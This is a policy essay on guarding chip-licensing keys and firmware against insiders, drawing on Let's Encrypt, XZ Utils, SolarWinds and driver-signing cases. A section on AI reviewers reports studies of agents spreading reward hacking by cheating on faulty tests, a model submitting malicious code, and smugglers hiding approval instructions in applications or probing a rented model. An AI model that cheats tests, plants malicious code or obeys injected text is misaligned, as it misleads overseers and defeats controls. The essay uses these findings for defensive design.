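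At Let's Encrypt, people decide what the automated signing systems may do. Like other certificate authorities, it needs trusted staff to create its root keys and sign with them. ISRG's policy (2025) also keeps those keys offline, and nobody who can install software on the signing systems can change the core code alone. The big decisions are rare. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) describes one ceremony in September 2025 that created two new root authorities and six intermediate ones, which sign everyday certificates.

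Let's Encrypt has had failures in both its automated checks and its human review of code. In January 2022, it had to revoke about two million certificates because of one error in the automated checks. In June 2025, a developer typed one wrong letter in a command and released code that no colleague had reviewed, according to *Deployed Unreviewed Boulder Code* (jsha, 2025). The rules required a second person's approval, but the software that built the release did not check for it. An outside developer noticed after the code had been live for four days. The unreviewed change only deleted unused lines, so no certificates were affected. Let's Encrypt has since made its software reject unreviewed releases.

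The people who handle root keys made a mistake too. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that the certificates linking its new root keys to the old ones lacked a required field. Staff learned of this in May 2026, eight months after creating the new roots, and stopped issuing all certificates. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026) shows that issuing resumed after about two and a half hours. A licensing office could also stop for a few hours without disrupting customers, as long as they renewed a few days before their licenses ran out.

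Let's Encrypt is good evidence that machines can sign safely once an applicant is known to qualify, but it is little help in deciding who qualifies for a chip license. A computer can test whether somebody controls a web address, but no such test shows whether a Malaysian company is a front for smugglers.

### How Microsoft came to sign a rootkit

Microsoft's driver-signing program is more like licensing in that it depends partly on knowing who the customer is. In June 2021, the German security company G DATA received an alert about a driver called Netfilter. Its analysts first suspected a false alarm because the driver had Microsoft's signature. G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021) reports that the driver was a rootkit, malware that runs in the most privileged part of the operating system. It redirected the victim's internet traffic, and Microsoft had signed an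 older version in March.

Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) says that someone submitted the drivers through the normal program, without stealing a key. The apparent aim was to help gamers in China fake their location. Microsoft suspended the submitter's account and promised to refine its checks on partners and drivers, but it did not explain how Netfilter had passed the existing checks.

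Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* describes later cases of malware with valid Microsoft signatures, even though companies must register and hold an Extended Validation certificate before they can submit a driver. In one case, Microsoft blamed the abuse of several developer accounts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft acknowledges many Windows 11, Windows 10 WHQL drivers were actually malware*. SC Media reports the security company SentinelOne's theory that a supplier was selling the signing process as a service to several criminal groups.

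A licensed chip owner could sell places on its list of chips in a similar way. The office should therefore approve both the customer and the list of chips, and review them again when either changes.

### A design with two keys

The following design would let machines sign while limiting what anyone can get them to sign.

1. The chip's firmware contains the public half of a master license key. The private half stays offline, and a quorum of officials uses it once a month. (If several regulators share it, they can use a threshold signature.)
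2. The quorum signs an authorization for an online key, which will sign that month's licenses. The authorization sets a quota of signatures, a maximum allowance for each license and the license numbers that the key may use.
3. The online key sits in an HSM that refuses to sign once it reaches the quota, or if the chip is not on the list of eligible chips.
4. Two officials from different departments, such as customer vetting and enforcement, must approve any new customer, large batch or change of rule. The HSM accepts a change to its list only with both their signatures.

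The chip first checks the online key's authorization against the master key, then checks the license against the online key. The online key should last only about a month, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. By comparison, an intermediate certificate at Let's Encrypt can last up to eight years.

That expiry is hard to enforce because a chip without a network connection may have no trustworthy clock. License numbers could be used instead, since Petrie's chips reject any license whose number isn't higher than the last one used. If March's online key may sign only number 14 and April's only number 15, a thief with March's key can give each chip at most one month's allowance. The chip enforces this limit even if the thief signs licenses on another computer, where the HSM's quota doesn't apply.

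One number a month is too few, because Petrie's chips lose their remaining allowance when the owner switches them off. A chip that restarted on March 3 would stand idle until April. The authorization could allow three numbers a month, but a stolen key could then provide up to three months of use per chip. Customers who seem honest might also save spare licenses for later. Petrie suggests that the regulator require chips to prove they have used their old licenses before it issues more.

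The checks need to run inside the HSM. If they ran on the server connected to it, an intruder on that server could skip them and get anything signed, as happened at DigiNotar. Some HSMs can run their owner's code, but they may not have room for the full list of chips. Five million chip identities of 16 bytes each take up 80 megabytes. The HSM can instead store a 32-byte hash calculated from the whole list. Each request then includes 23 more hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte, which the HSM uses to verify that the chip is on the list.

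Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, an essay by a security practitioner, recommends a similar split for certificate authorities. One component approves the request, and another holds the key and independently checks that the request fits an allowed profile. Anyone who takes over the first component can get signatures only for requests that fit the profile.

### What one bad approval can cost

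One bad approval can give away at most the batch size times the license length in chip time. At the B300 rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, a one-month license for 10,000 chips is worth $51.8 million. The table shows what happens when the office changes the batch size or the license length, assuming five million chips and two officials who each spend two hours on every batch.

| Chips per batch | License length | Worst loss from one approval | Decisions per working day | Officials needed |
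|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One year | $630 million | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 10,000 | One month | $51.8 million | 24 | 13 |
| 5,000 | One month | $25.9 million | 48 | 27 |
| 10,000 | Half a month | $25.9 million | 48 | 27 |
| 5,000 | Half a month | $12.9 million | 96 | 53 |
| 1,000 | One month | $5.2 million | 240 | 133 |

The worst loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions in a year, is always about $311 billion, which is a year's rent on all five million chips. Halving the worst loss therefore doubles the number of decisions, whether the office approves half as many chips at a time or issues licenses that last half as long.

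Shorter licenses let the office correct a mistake sooner, but they double the number of signatures and use up the chip's protected memory faster. If each license permanently uses one bit, monthly licenses take 60 bits over five years and half-monthly ones take 120, which is more than some chips may have to spare. Smaller batches use no extra memory, and the extra 14 officials would cost very little next to $26 million.

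These limits hold only if every renewal needs a fresh decision. An understaffed office would be tempted to renew unchanged batches automatically, and a bad approval would then last until someone noticed. A sensible compromise is to allow automatic renewals for three months before officials review the customer again. This would cut the 24 decisions a day to eight, but triple the worst loss to $155 million.

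With 13 officials and 24 decisions a day, each official takes part in three or four, so a corrupt pair who always worked together could give away nearly $200 million in a day. The HSM should therefore also limit how many new chips any one official can add in a month. It has to limit each customer's total growth too, or smugglers will split their chips into batches small enough to avoid attention, as money launderers do with deposits.

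### Making unusual requests wait

Some requests should take effect only after a fixed wait of, say, three days. These would include a customer's first batch, a sudden increase in its number of chips, a chip that last belonged to someone else, and any change to the rules. During the wait, the system would notify the customer's registered contact and an enforcement official who had no part in the approval. If someone had added 500 smuggled chips to an honest company's list, the company would learn of it before those chips received a license.

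A delay also helps an official whose family is being held hostage. The official can approve the request as ordered, and the police then have three days before the kidnappers get anything. Kidnappers who know about the delay may hold their captives longer, but they may also choose an easier target.

Any one official should be able to stop a waiting request, but releasing it again should require two. The delay only helps if someone reads the notices, so the office should assign a specific person to review each one.

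Leaving 10,000 new B300s idle for three days costs $5.2 million in rent. Customers can avoid most of this cost by applying for licenses while the chips are in transit, since the chipmaker knows each chip's identity when it leaves the factory. In emergencies, the office could offer an immediate one-day license to chips already on the list. Even if an official misused these licenses for 10,000 chips, the loss would be about $1.7 million.

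### Reviewers who stop looking

An official who handles several batches a day may go months without seeing a dishonest one. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

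People can also start ignoring warnings when they get too many. A review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts in hospital computer systems. Overriding them was often reasonable because many were unimportant. But Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that doctors became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. CrossCert's managers behaved fairly typically when they overrode every warning about the word "test".

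Two officials who each miss 30 percent of dishonest batches will both miss only 9 percent if their errors are independent, but a second reviewer who knows what the first one decided may add less protection. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicine to children in an Australian hospital that required a second nurse to check many of the doses. In nearly all of these checks, the first nurse told the second what to expect, and the researchers found no significant reduction in errors from the mandatory checks. In a licensing office, the second official should record a decision before seeing the first one's.

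The evidence comes from pictures and pills, and an official who has two hours for an application may do better than someone glancing at a screen. A licensing office could easily test this by planting forged applications, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. If it planted 300 a year among 6,000 real batches, officials would see roughly one every working day, and managers could measure how many each official caught. Reviewing each forgery twice, for two hours each time, would take 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job. The forgeries should use chip identities that belong to no real chip, so that approving one by mistake does no harm.

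### Can AI agents do the approving?

An AI agent doesn't get bored, has no family to threaten, and could check all 10,000 chips in a batch against shipping records. A licensing office will therefore be tempted to let a team of agents do most of the work. Two studies from November 2026 offer evidence about how that might turn out.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to single agents and to teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59, 36 and 35 percentage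 points with the three models where it was largest, and about 5 points and 1 point with two older or smaller models.

The agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Requiring each agent to get another agent's approval did not reliably help, even when the reviewer's instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

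These agents were writing software and had to trade safety against cost, so the gap may be a different size in license reviews. But the result about approvals still counts against having one agent check ownership, another check location and a third approve their work. One reviewer should be responsible for the whole application.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, with about 20,000 agents in total. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated,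 compared with 2 percent of the others.

Correcting the record afterwards, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, only cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In a licensing office, agents could treat one improper approval in the files as a precedent, and might keep following it even after it was revoked.

Other results are more encouraging. An AI reviewer that Vaid added approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which suggests that agents can be strict judges of other agents' work. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time within the same conversation. When a new agent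 took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. An office could therefore start a new agent for every application and not show it earlier decisions.

### Do two copies of one model count as two people?

Suppose a model misses 5 percent of forged applications. If two copies made mistakes independently, only 0.25 percent would get past both. But the copies have the same training, so they will often miss the same forgeries. If the second copy misses 80 percent of the forgeries that got past the first, 4 percent still get through, just one percentage point fewer than with a single copy. These figures are invented, and an office would have to measure the real overlap with planted forgeries.

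A smuggler can increase the overlap between the two copies' errors. Anyone who can rent the same model can test forged applications on it until it accepts one, then submit that one to the office. It will probably get past both copies, even if they rarely err on ordinary forgeries. Testing forgeries on human officials in advance is harder. A smuggler might also hide text in the application that instructs the model to approve it.

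Two copies of the same AI model usually also have the same administrator. Anyone who can change their instructions, or the software that passes on their answers, controls both votes. Two copies should therefore count as one reviewer at most. There is a stronger case for counting models from two different companies, run by two different departments, as two reviewers, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

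An AI agent is safest as an extra reviewer that can hold up a batch but can't approve one. Two officials would still have to approve each batch, so a smuggler couldn't get one approved just by fooling or taking over the agent. The officials could overrule the agent after the three-day wait. If it wrongly held up 2 percent of legitimate batches, officials would have 120 extra reviews a year, or about one every two working days, which is few enough for them to take each one seriously.

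## What if an insider corrupts the code before anyone is asked to sign it?

Suppose an engineer at a chipmaker hides a flaw in the firmware's source code a month before a release is signed. Three signers from two organizations separately download the image and compare all 64 characters of its hash with the approved one before unlocking the HSM. They will still sign the flawed image, because the hash matches and none of them has read the code.

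An insider who corrupts the code before it is signed needs no accomplice among the signers, and every entry in the signing log will match an approved release. The insider must instead get past the colleagues who review code, the people who run the build server and anyone who tests the finished image.

### A trusted maintainer at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program found in most versions of Linux. One volunteer had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces how Tan took over much of the project. Tan reviewed other people's code competently, corrected documentation and answered users' questions. Accounts that were probably fake pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help. By December 2022, Tan was publishing the releases.

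Only eight of Tan's changes contained malicious code, all of them made in 2024. Together they created a backdoor that let the holder of a particular secret key get into servers through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Most of the backdoor was disguised as two compressed test files, which reviewers would expect to look like gibberish. Tan added the line that activated it only to the release archive, which Linux distributors download and build from, and not to the project's public source code. Such archives normally differ a little from the public source, so the extra line did not stand out.

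The original maintainer could see changes to the public source, but apparently nobody else had to approve a release. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor by luck. He noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and that a memory-checking tool reported errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He raised the alarm less than five weeks after the first bad release, when the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

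A chipmaker has advantages over a volunteer project, since it knows its engineers' real names and has more than one person looking after the firmware. But an employee starts with much of the trust that Tan spent two years earning. Lucky discoveries are also less likely when the firmware's source is secret, because few outsiders can examine it as Freund examined XZ.

### A build server at SolarWinds

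SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders got into the company's development systems on September 4, 2019 and soon began practicing how to insert code into Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they later put on the build server.

The tool checked every second whether the server was building Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then put the original back when the build finished. It also suppressed compiler warnings about the added code. The tool replaced the file only if it was the version the intruders expected, because a failed build would have made engineers investigate.

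SolarWinds signed the backdoored build of Orion and sent it to customers as a routine update. Its developers could have reviewed every line of Orion's source without finding the backdoor, because it was in the source folder only while a build was running. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own company. SC Media reported that SolarWinds had earlier received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seem to have been related to the attack.

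The SolarWinds intruders were outsiders and had to learn how the company built its software. An administrator of a chipmaker's build server would already know how the chipmaker builds its firmware, and could make the same swap without breaking in.

### Nvidia's accidental unlock

The attackers spent more than two years preparing at XZ Utils and about half a year at SolarWinds, but Nvidia removed one of its own hardware restrictions by mistake. In early 2021, it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Lapsus$ later demanded that Nvidia remove this limiter. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* quotes Nvidia's assurance that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". It relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

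That March, Nvidia released a beta driver, version 470.05, to developers and people testing Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that cards using it could mine at full speed. An Nvidia spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

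Nvidia's statement didn't explain what review the driver had gone through. Because the driver was properly signed, the cards accepted it, and changing one of three components was enough to undo the limit. Engineers working on licensed chips would presumably also want code that turns off the license check during development. If that code got into a public release, smugglers would need only one copy.

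Nvidia would have caught its mistake with a simple test, by installing the finished driver and measuring the mining speed. A chipmaker could load each firmware image onto a chip that has no license and confirm that the chip halts. This works well against accidents, but an insider could write a backdoor that stays inactive until the chip receives one particular license number, which no tester would think to try.

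### How often do reviewers catch a flaw?

Experiments suggest that code reviewers miss many security flaws, even when nobody has tried to hide them.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code without telling them that the study was about security. Eighty of them got code with a textbook flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, and 52 found it. The other 66 got code that failed to reject a negative number, and only 14 noticed. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but 45 of the 66 people with the negative-number flaw never found it.

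That result is worrying for chip licensing, because Petrie's chips have to reject licenses with a negative allowance. An engineer who wanted to weaken the license check could leave out the test for negative values.

Telling reviewers what to look for helps a great deal. In another experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of code with two planted flaws. One wrote users' passwords into an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated hash function.

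| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated hash |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |

A shorter checklist, written with these very flaws in mind, did not significantly improve on the plain instruction either.

One reviewer with the instruction has a 61 percent chance of finding the outdated hash. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, it would take four reviewers without the instruction to match that chance, and about 20 to match one instructed reviewer's chance of finding the password in the log. A chipmaker should therefore tell reviewers to look for ways around the license check before it considers adding more.

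These were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and a firmware team should know its own code better. But the flaws were well-known types that nobody had disguised, and companies may not be preparing their staff to find harder ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most companies expect developers to check security during reviews but don't train them to do it.

### Bugs that could be honest mistakes

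A malicious change to the code can look harmless. Petrie's chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before. A programmer would write this test with the symbol ">". If an engineer added one character to make it ">=", the chip would also accept a number equal to the last one, and its owner could keep using the chip indefinitely by reloading the same week-long license every time it ran out.

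A colleague who spotted this would probably assume it was a slip, and the engineer could thank them, correct it and try something else a few months later. Genuine slips like this are common. In 2003, somebody tried to exploit that by breaking into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and adding two lines that looked like an ordinary error check. The check had one equals sign where a programmer would expect two, which would have let an attacker take full control of a machine running the code. Developers caught the change because the lines were missing from the main copy of the code, not because they looked suspicious.

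An engineer who can call the flaw a mistake is also cheaper to bribe. In the earlier example, the engineer refused anything below $1.25 million because getting caught would mean losing a career and going to prison. If investigators can't prove intent, the engineer may risk little more than embarrassment. The buyer also needs only a description of the flaw, not a special image. Every chip that runs the public release has the flaw, and a smuggler won't install the fix.

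### Splitting the work and rebuilding the image

A chipmaker should at least prevent people from approving their own code, and have software enforce this. Let's Encrypt had such a rule in June 2025, but its release software didn't check for the approval. The person who publishes a release should also be someone other than its author and reviewers. At XZ Utils, Tan wrote, reviewed and published the code.

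Splitting the jobs does nothing about a corrupted build server, so some companies also keep a signed record of how they built each program and from which source. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public standard for these records. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built, which mainly helps to catch mistakes.
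- Level 2 requires a dedicated build service to produce and sign the record, so that people can detect tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires protections on the build service itself, to prevent tampering during the build.

Tan prepared the bad XZ archives by hand, so a Level 2 record would have helped if Linux distributors had refused archives without one. It might not have helped at SolarWinds, where the build server would have recorded the clean source it was supposed to use while the compiler read the altered file. Level 3 is meant to prevent this, but it still depends on the build service's administrators being honest.

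In independent rebuilding, another organization compiles the same source on its own equipment and compares the hash of its result with the chipmaker's, so the signers don't have to trust one server. If the hashes differ, either someone has altered one of the builds or the two sides used different tools or settings, and the signers should wait to sign until they know which.

This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file. Compilers often add the date, a folder name or other details that vary between machines, and engineers have to remove these first. The chipmaker would also have to show its secret source code to the rebuilder. It could limit the risk of a leak by letting a regulator's staff rebuild the file in a locked room at the company, on computers that its build administrators can't access.

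| Defense | XZ Utils | SolarWinds | Nvidia's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every source change | Unlikely to help | No help | Might have helped |
| Separate author, reviewer and publisher | Probably | No help | Unknown |
| Signed build record | Yes, if distributors had insisted on it | Only with a well-protected server | No help |
| Independent rebuild | Yes, from the public source | Yes | No help |
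| Test of the restriction | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

Rebuilding would not have caught the development code in Nvidia's driver if that code was in the source, as Nvidia's statement suggests, because the rebuild would have included it too. The same goes for the extra equals sign in the license check. Rebuilding shows that the image matches the source, so reviewers still have to find what is wrong with the source.

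### Thompson's compiler

Even an exact match between two builds can be misleading if both organizations use the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack uses this in three steps.

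1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. The attacker builds this version once, installs it and deletes both changes from the source.

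Now all the source code is clean, but the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to the login program and passes both changes on to every later version of itself. Reading the source code, however carefully, will never reveal this. At a chipmaker, the target would be the license check instead of the login program.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and the builds are repeatable, the final file should match it exactly. If someone has corrupted it, the files will differ unless the unrelated compiler has been corrupted in the same way. The test is laborious, but a chipmaker would need to repeat it only when it changed compilers. Most insiders would probably not attack the compiler,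 because hiding a flaw in ordinary code is much easier.

### When AI writes the code

Code review normally involves two people, an author and a reviewer, but at some companies AI now writes most of the code. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 90 percent of the company's code. Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there in August. There appears to be no public figure for how much of Nvidia's firmware AI writes.

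If an engineer asks an AI agent for a change and then approves the result, only one person is involved. A chipmaker that wants two-person control should treat the engineer who gave the instructions as the author and require someone else to approve the code. Otherwise, a corrupt engineer could ask for a flawed license check, approve it and blame the AI if anyone noticed. The AI may also be at fault. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

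Reviewers also have more code to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that each engineer's code output tripled in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that reviewers skim many changes instead of reading them closely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Neither a human nor an AI had reviewed 61 percent of them, AI alone had reviewed most of the rest, and a human had reviewed only 16 percent. But many of these projects may review few changes of any kind. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people had reviewed about 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones. However, more than a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions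 to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human-written changes.

AI also makes review more thorough. Anthropic's review tool, which it sells, raised the share of changes receiving substantive comments from 16 to 54 percent. In one case, it caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they would have missed it. The tool can't approve changes, so Anthropic leaves approval to people.

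The Linux kernel provides a larger test. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced in March 2026 an AI reviewer that had found 53 percent of 1,000 recent bugs, up from just over 30 percent a couple of months before. The sample contained only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it doesn't show how many they catch. Still, an AI reviewer that finds about half of the bugs people miss is a valuable addition to human review.

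The rate of false alarms is disputed. Gushchin, who works at Google, says the tool is rarely completely wrong but sometimes nitpicks. Kozlowski (2026), a kernel maintainer, strongly disagrees. In *Stop false review statements*, he complains of many false positives and objects to the tool issuing the formal statement by which a reviewer vouches for a change. He has a point about the statement, because a company can discipline an employee who knowingly vouches for bad code but can't deter a program that way.

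These bugs were also unintentional, whereas a corrupt engineer could keep rewriting a deliberate flaw until the AI reviewer stopped objecting. The chipmaker can make this harder by running an additional AI review that engineers can't try out in advance, and by keeping every rejected draft. If an engineer had written ten versions of the same line in the license check, that would be a good reason to question them.

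### Urgent fixes

AI tools are also finding security flaws faster than many companies can fix them. Suppose two people need four hours each to review a firmware fix. Five fixes a month take 40 hours, but 100 take 800, which is full-time work for about five people. A company without that many reviewers has to delay fixes, combine them into large releases that are harder to read, or review them less carefully. If attackers are already using one of the flaws, managers will be tempted to skip the review.

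An insider can hide a flaw in an urgent fix. Tan did something similar at XZ Utils. The backdoor in the first bad release caused memory errors, so two weeks later Tan published a version that seemed to fix them but contained an improved backdoor.

A chipmaker could limit what an emergency release may change. The code that checks licenses and the public keys it uses would have to be identical to those in the last fully reviewed version, and the release system could compare them automatically. Reviewers could then concentrate on the few lines that changed. This safeguard is less reliable if the rest of the firmware can alter the license check while the chip is running, so it would be better to run the check on a separate small processor with its own memory.

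Some emergency fixes can also wait a day. If attackers need network access to exploit a flaw, data centers can block that access while the reviewers finish. When a fix can't wait, a full review after its release is still worth doing, because it may expose the insider.

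## How far can private-sector key holders be vetted?

Quorums, separated duties and code review all work better when fewer of the participants are corrupt. If people act independently and vetting halved the share of dishonest staff from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the chance that at least three of seven signers were dishonest would fall from 0.38 percent to about 0.05 percent. Even mediocre screening could therefore be worth having. But a chipmaker has much less power to investigate its employees than the armed forces do, and the evidence that vetting works is weaker than one might expect.

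### Five vetting regimes

About four million people hold a US security clearance, which lets them see classified information. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their debts, drug use, criminal record and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and a government agency decides whether to grant the clearance. Investigators used to repeat these checks every five or ten years for most holders. Now computers search criminal, financial and other records continually, so an arrest can raise an alert within days.

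A chipmaker can't get security clearances for its signers just by requesting them. The Steady State and Cash (2026) explain in *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* that a person's clearance, a company's eligibility for classified work and access to particular secrets are three separate decisions. A government agency normally has to sponsor the company for a contract that involves classified information, and a commercial firmware key isn't classified.

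The Personnel Reliability Program, which decides who may join a two-person team working with nuclear weapons, also uses medical records and constant observation. Supervisors, colleagues and doctors must report anything that might make someone unreliable, such as heavy drinking, and a commander can suspend that person immediately.

The securities industry does far less. Since the 1970s, US law has required brokers and similar firms to send the fingerprints of most staff to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. A felony conviction in the past ten years generally keeps someone out of the business unless regulators make an exception. IANA, which manages the internet's root key, checks the backgrounds of people in trusted roles and repeats the checks at least every five years, although no law requires it to.

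The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the access rules for private power plants in the United States.

| Regime | People covered | Main checks | Repeats | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Anyone who needs classified information | Criminal record, finances, foreign ties, interviews | Continual record searches | A government agency |
| Personnel Reliability Program | People who work with nuclear weapons | Clearance, medical history, behavior | Constant observation | Usually a commander |
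| NRC access rules | Plant staff and contractors with unescorted or remote access | FBI record, credit, past jobs, psychological assessment, drug tests | Every three or five years, plus a yearly review by a supervisor | The plant's operator |
| Securities fingerprinting | Most staff, officers and directors of brokers | FBI record | Usually none | The firm, within legal limits |
| Root key | People in trusted roles | Background check | At least every five years | IANA |

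### Why the power-plant rules fit best

A nuclear power plant, like a chipmaker, is a private business whose employees could do great public harm, and most never handle a classified document. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells the operator what to check and inspects the results, but the operator's own "reviewing official" decides who gets in. Anyone the official turns down can ask for a review.

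The rules cover anyone who could affect safety or security by electronic means, even from outside the plant. Most people have their criminal and credit records rechecked every five years, but administrators of important computer networks and officials who grant access are rechecked every three. A chip licensing law could apply the shorter interval to administrators of HSMs and build servers.

Operators also have to share information about people they have refused. Without a similar rule for chipmakers, an engineer suspected of taking a bribe at one company could leave and get a job signing firmware at another.

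Most importantly, the NRC's rules provide legal authority to check FBI criminal records. The FBI doesn't normally give these records to a private employer unless a law allows it, and Congress passed such a law for nuclear plants in 1986. A chipmaker acting on its own would have to rely on commercial background checks, which search courthouse records and can miss convictions in places the checker didn't search.

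The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker on physical control. Plants are fenced and have permanent NRC inspectors on site, while firmware engineers may work from home in several countries. A yearly review by a supervisor who rarely meets them would therefore reveal less.

### What US law lets an employer ask

An employer needs an employee's written permission to buy their credit report, and must show them the report before using it against them. A private employer may not fire someone solely because they have gone bankrupt. Some states restrict credit checks further, including California, where Nvidia is based. California forbids them for most jobs but makes exceptions for managers and people with access to trade secrets, which would probably cover firmware signers.

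The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from asking staff to take a lie-detector test. A chipmaker could ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, such as the suspected theft of its key, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that employee, but it couldn't test every signer once a year. The government can test the staff of some defense and intelligence contractors, but a company doesn't qualify as one by making firmware. An employer also can't demand a current employee's health records unless they bear on the job, so it couldn't copy the Personnel Reliability Program without a new law.

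Discrimination law prevents an employer from treating ancestry as a security risk. A chipmaker that refused to let engineers born in China sign firmware would be discriminating by national origin. It could ask about close ties to foreign officials, but only if it asked every signer and judged their answers by the same standard. Separate rules protect US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from citizenship discrimination.

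Companies have broken these rules while trying to obey export controls, which restrict what some foreign employees may see. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. Both sets of discrimination rules make exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes by law, but not for a citizenship requirement that a chipmaker sets on its own.

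The argument for these limits is about security as well as morality. John Walker and Aldrich Ames, two of the most damaging American spies, were born in the United States and sold secrets for money, so a company that concentrated on immigrants would have focused on the wrong people.

### Engineers in several countries

Nvidia has large engineering teams outside the United States, including in Israel, India and Taiwan. An FBI check reveals little about someone who has never lived in America. In the European Union, employers can generally process criminal records only where national law permits it. An employee's consent may not be enough, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

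A chipmaker could keep its signers and HSM administrators in a few countries where it can check everyone to a similar standard. This is practical for a dozen people but much less so for the hundreds who may write firmware, so code from other offices would need review by someone who has passed the full checks.

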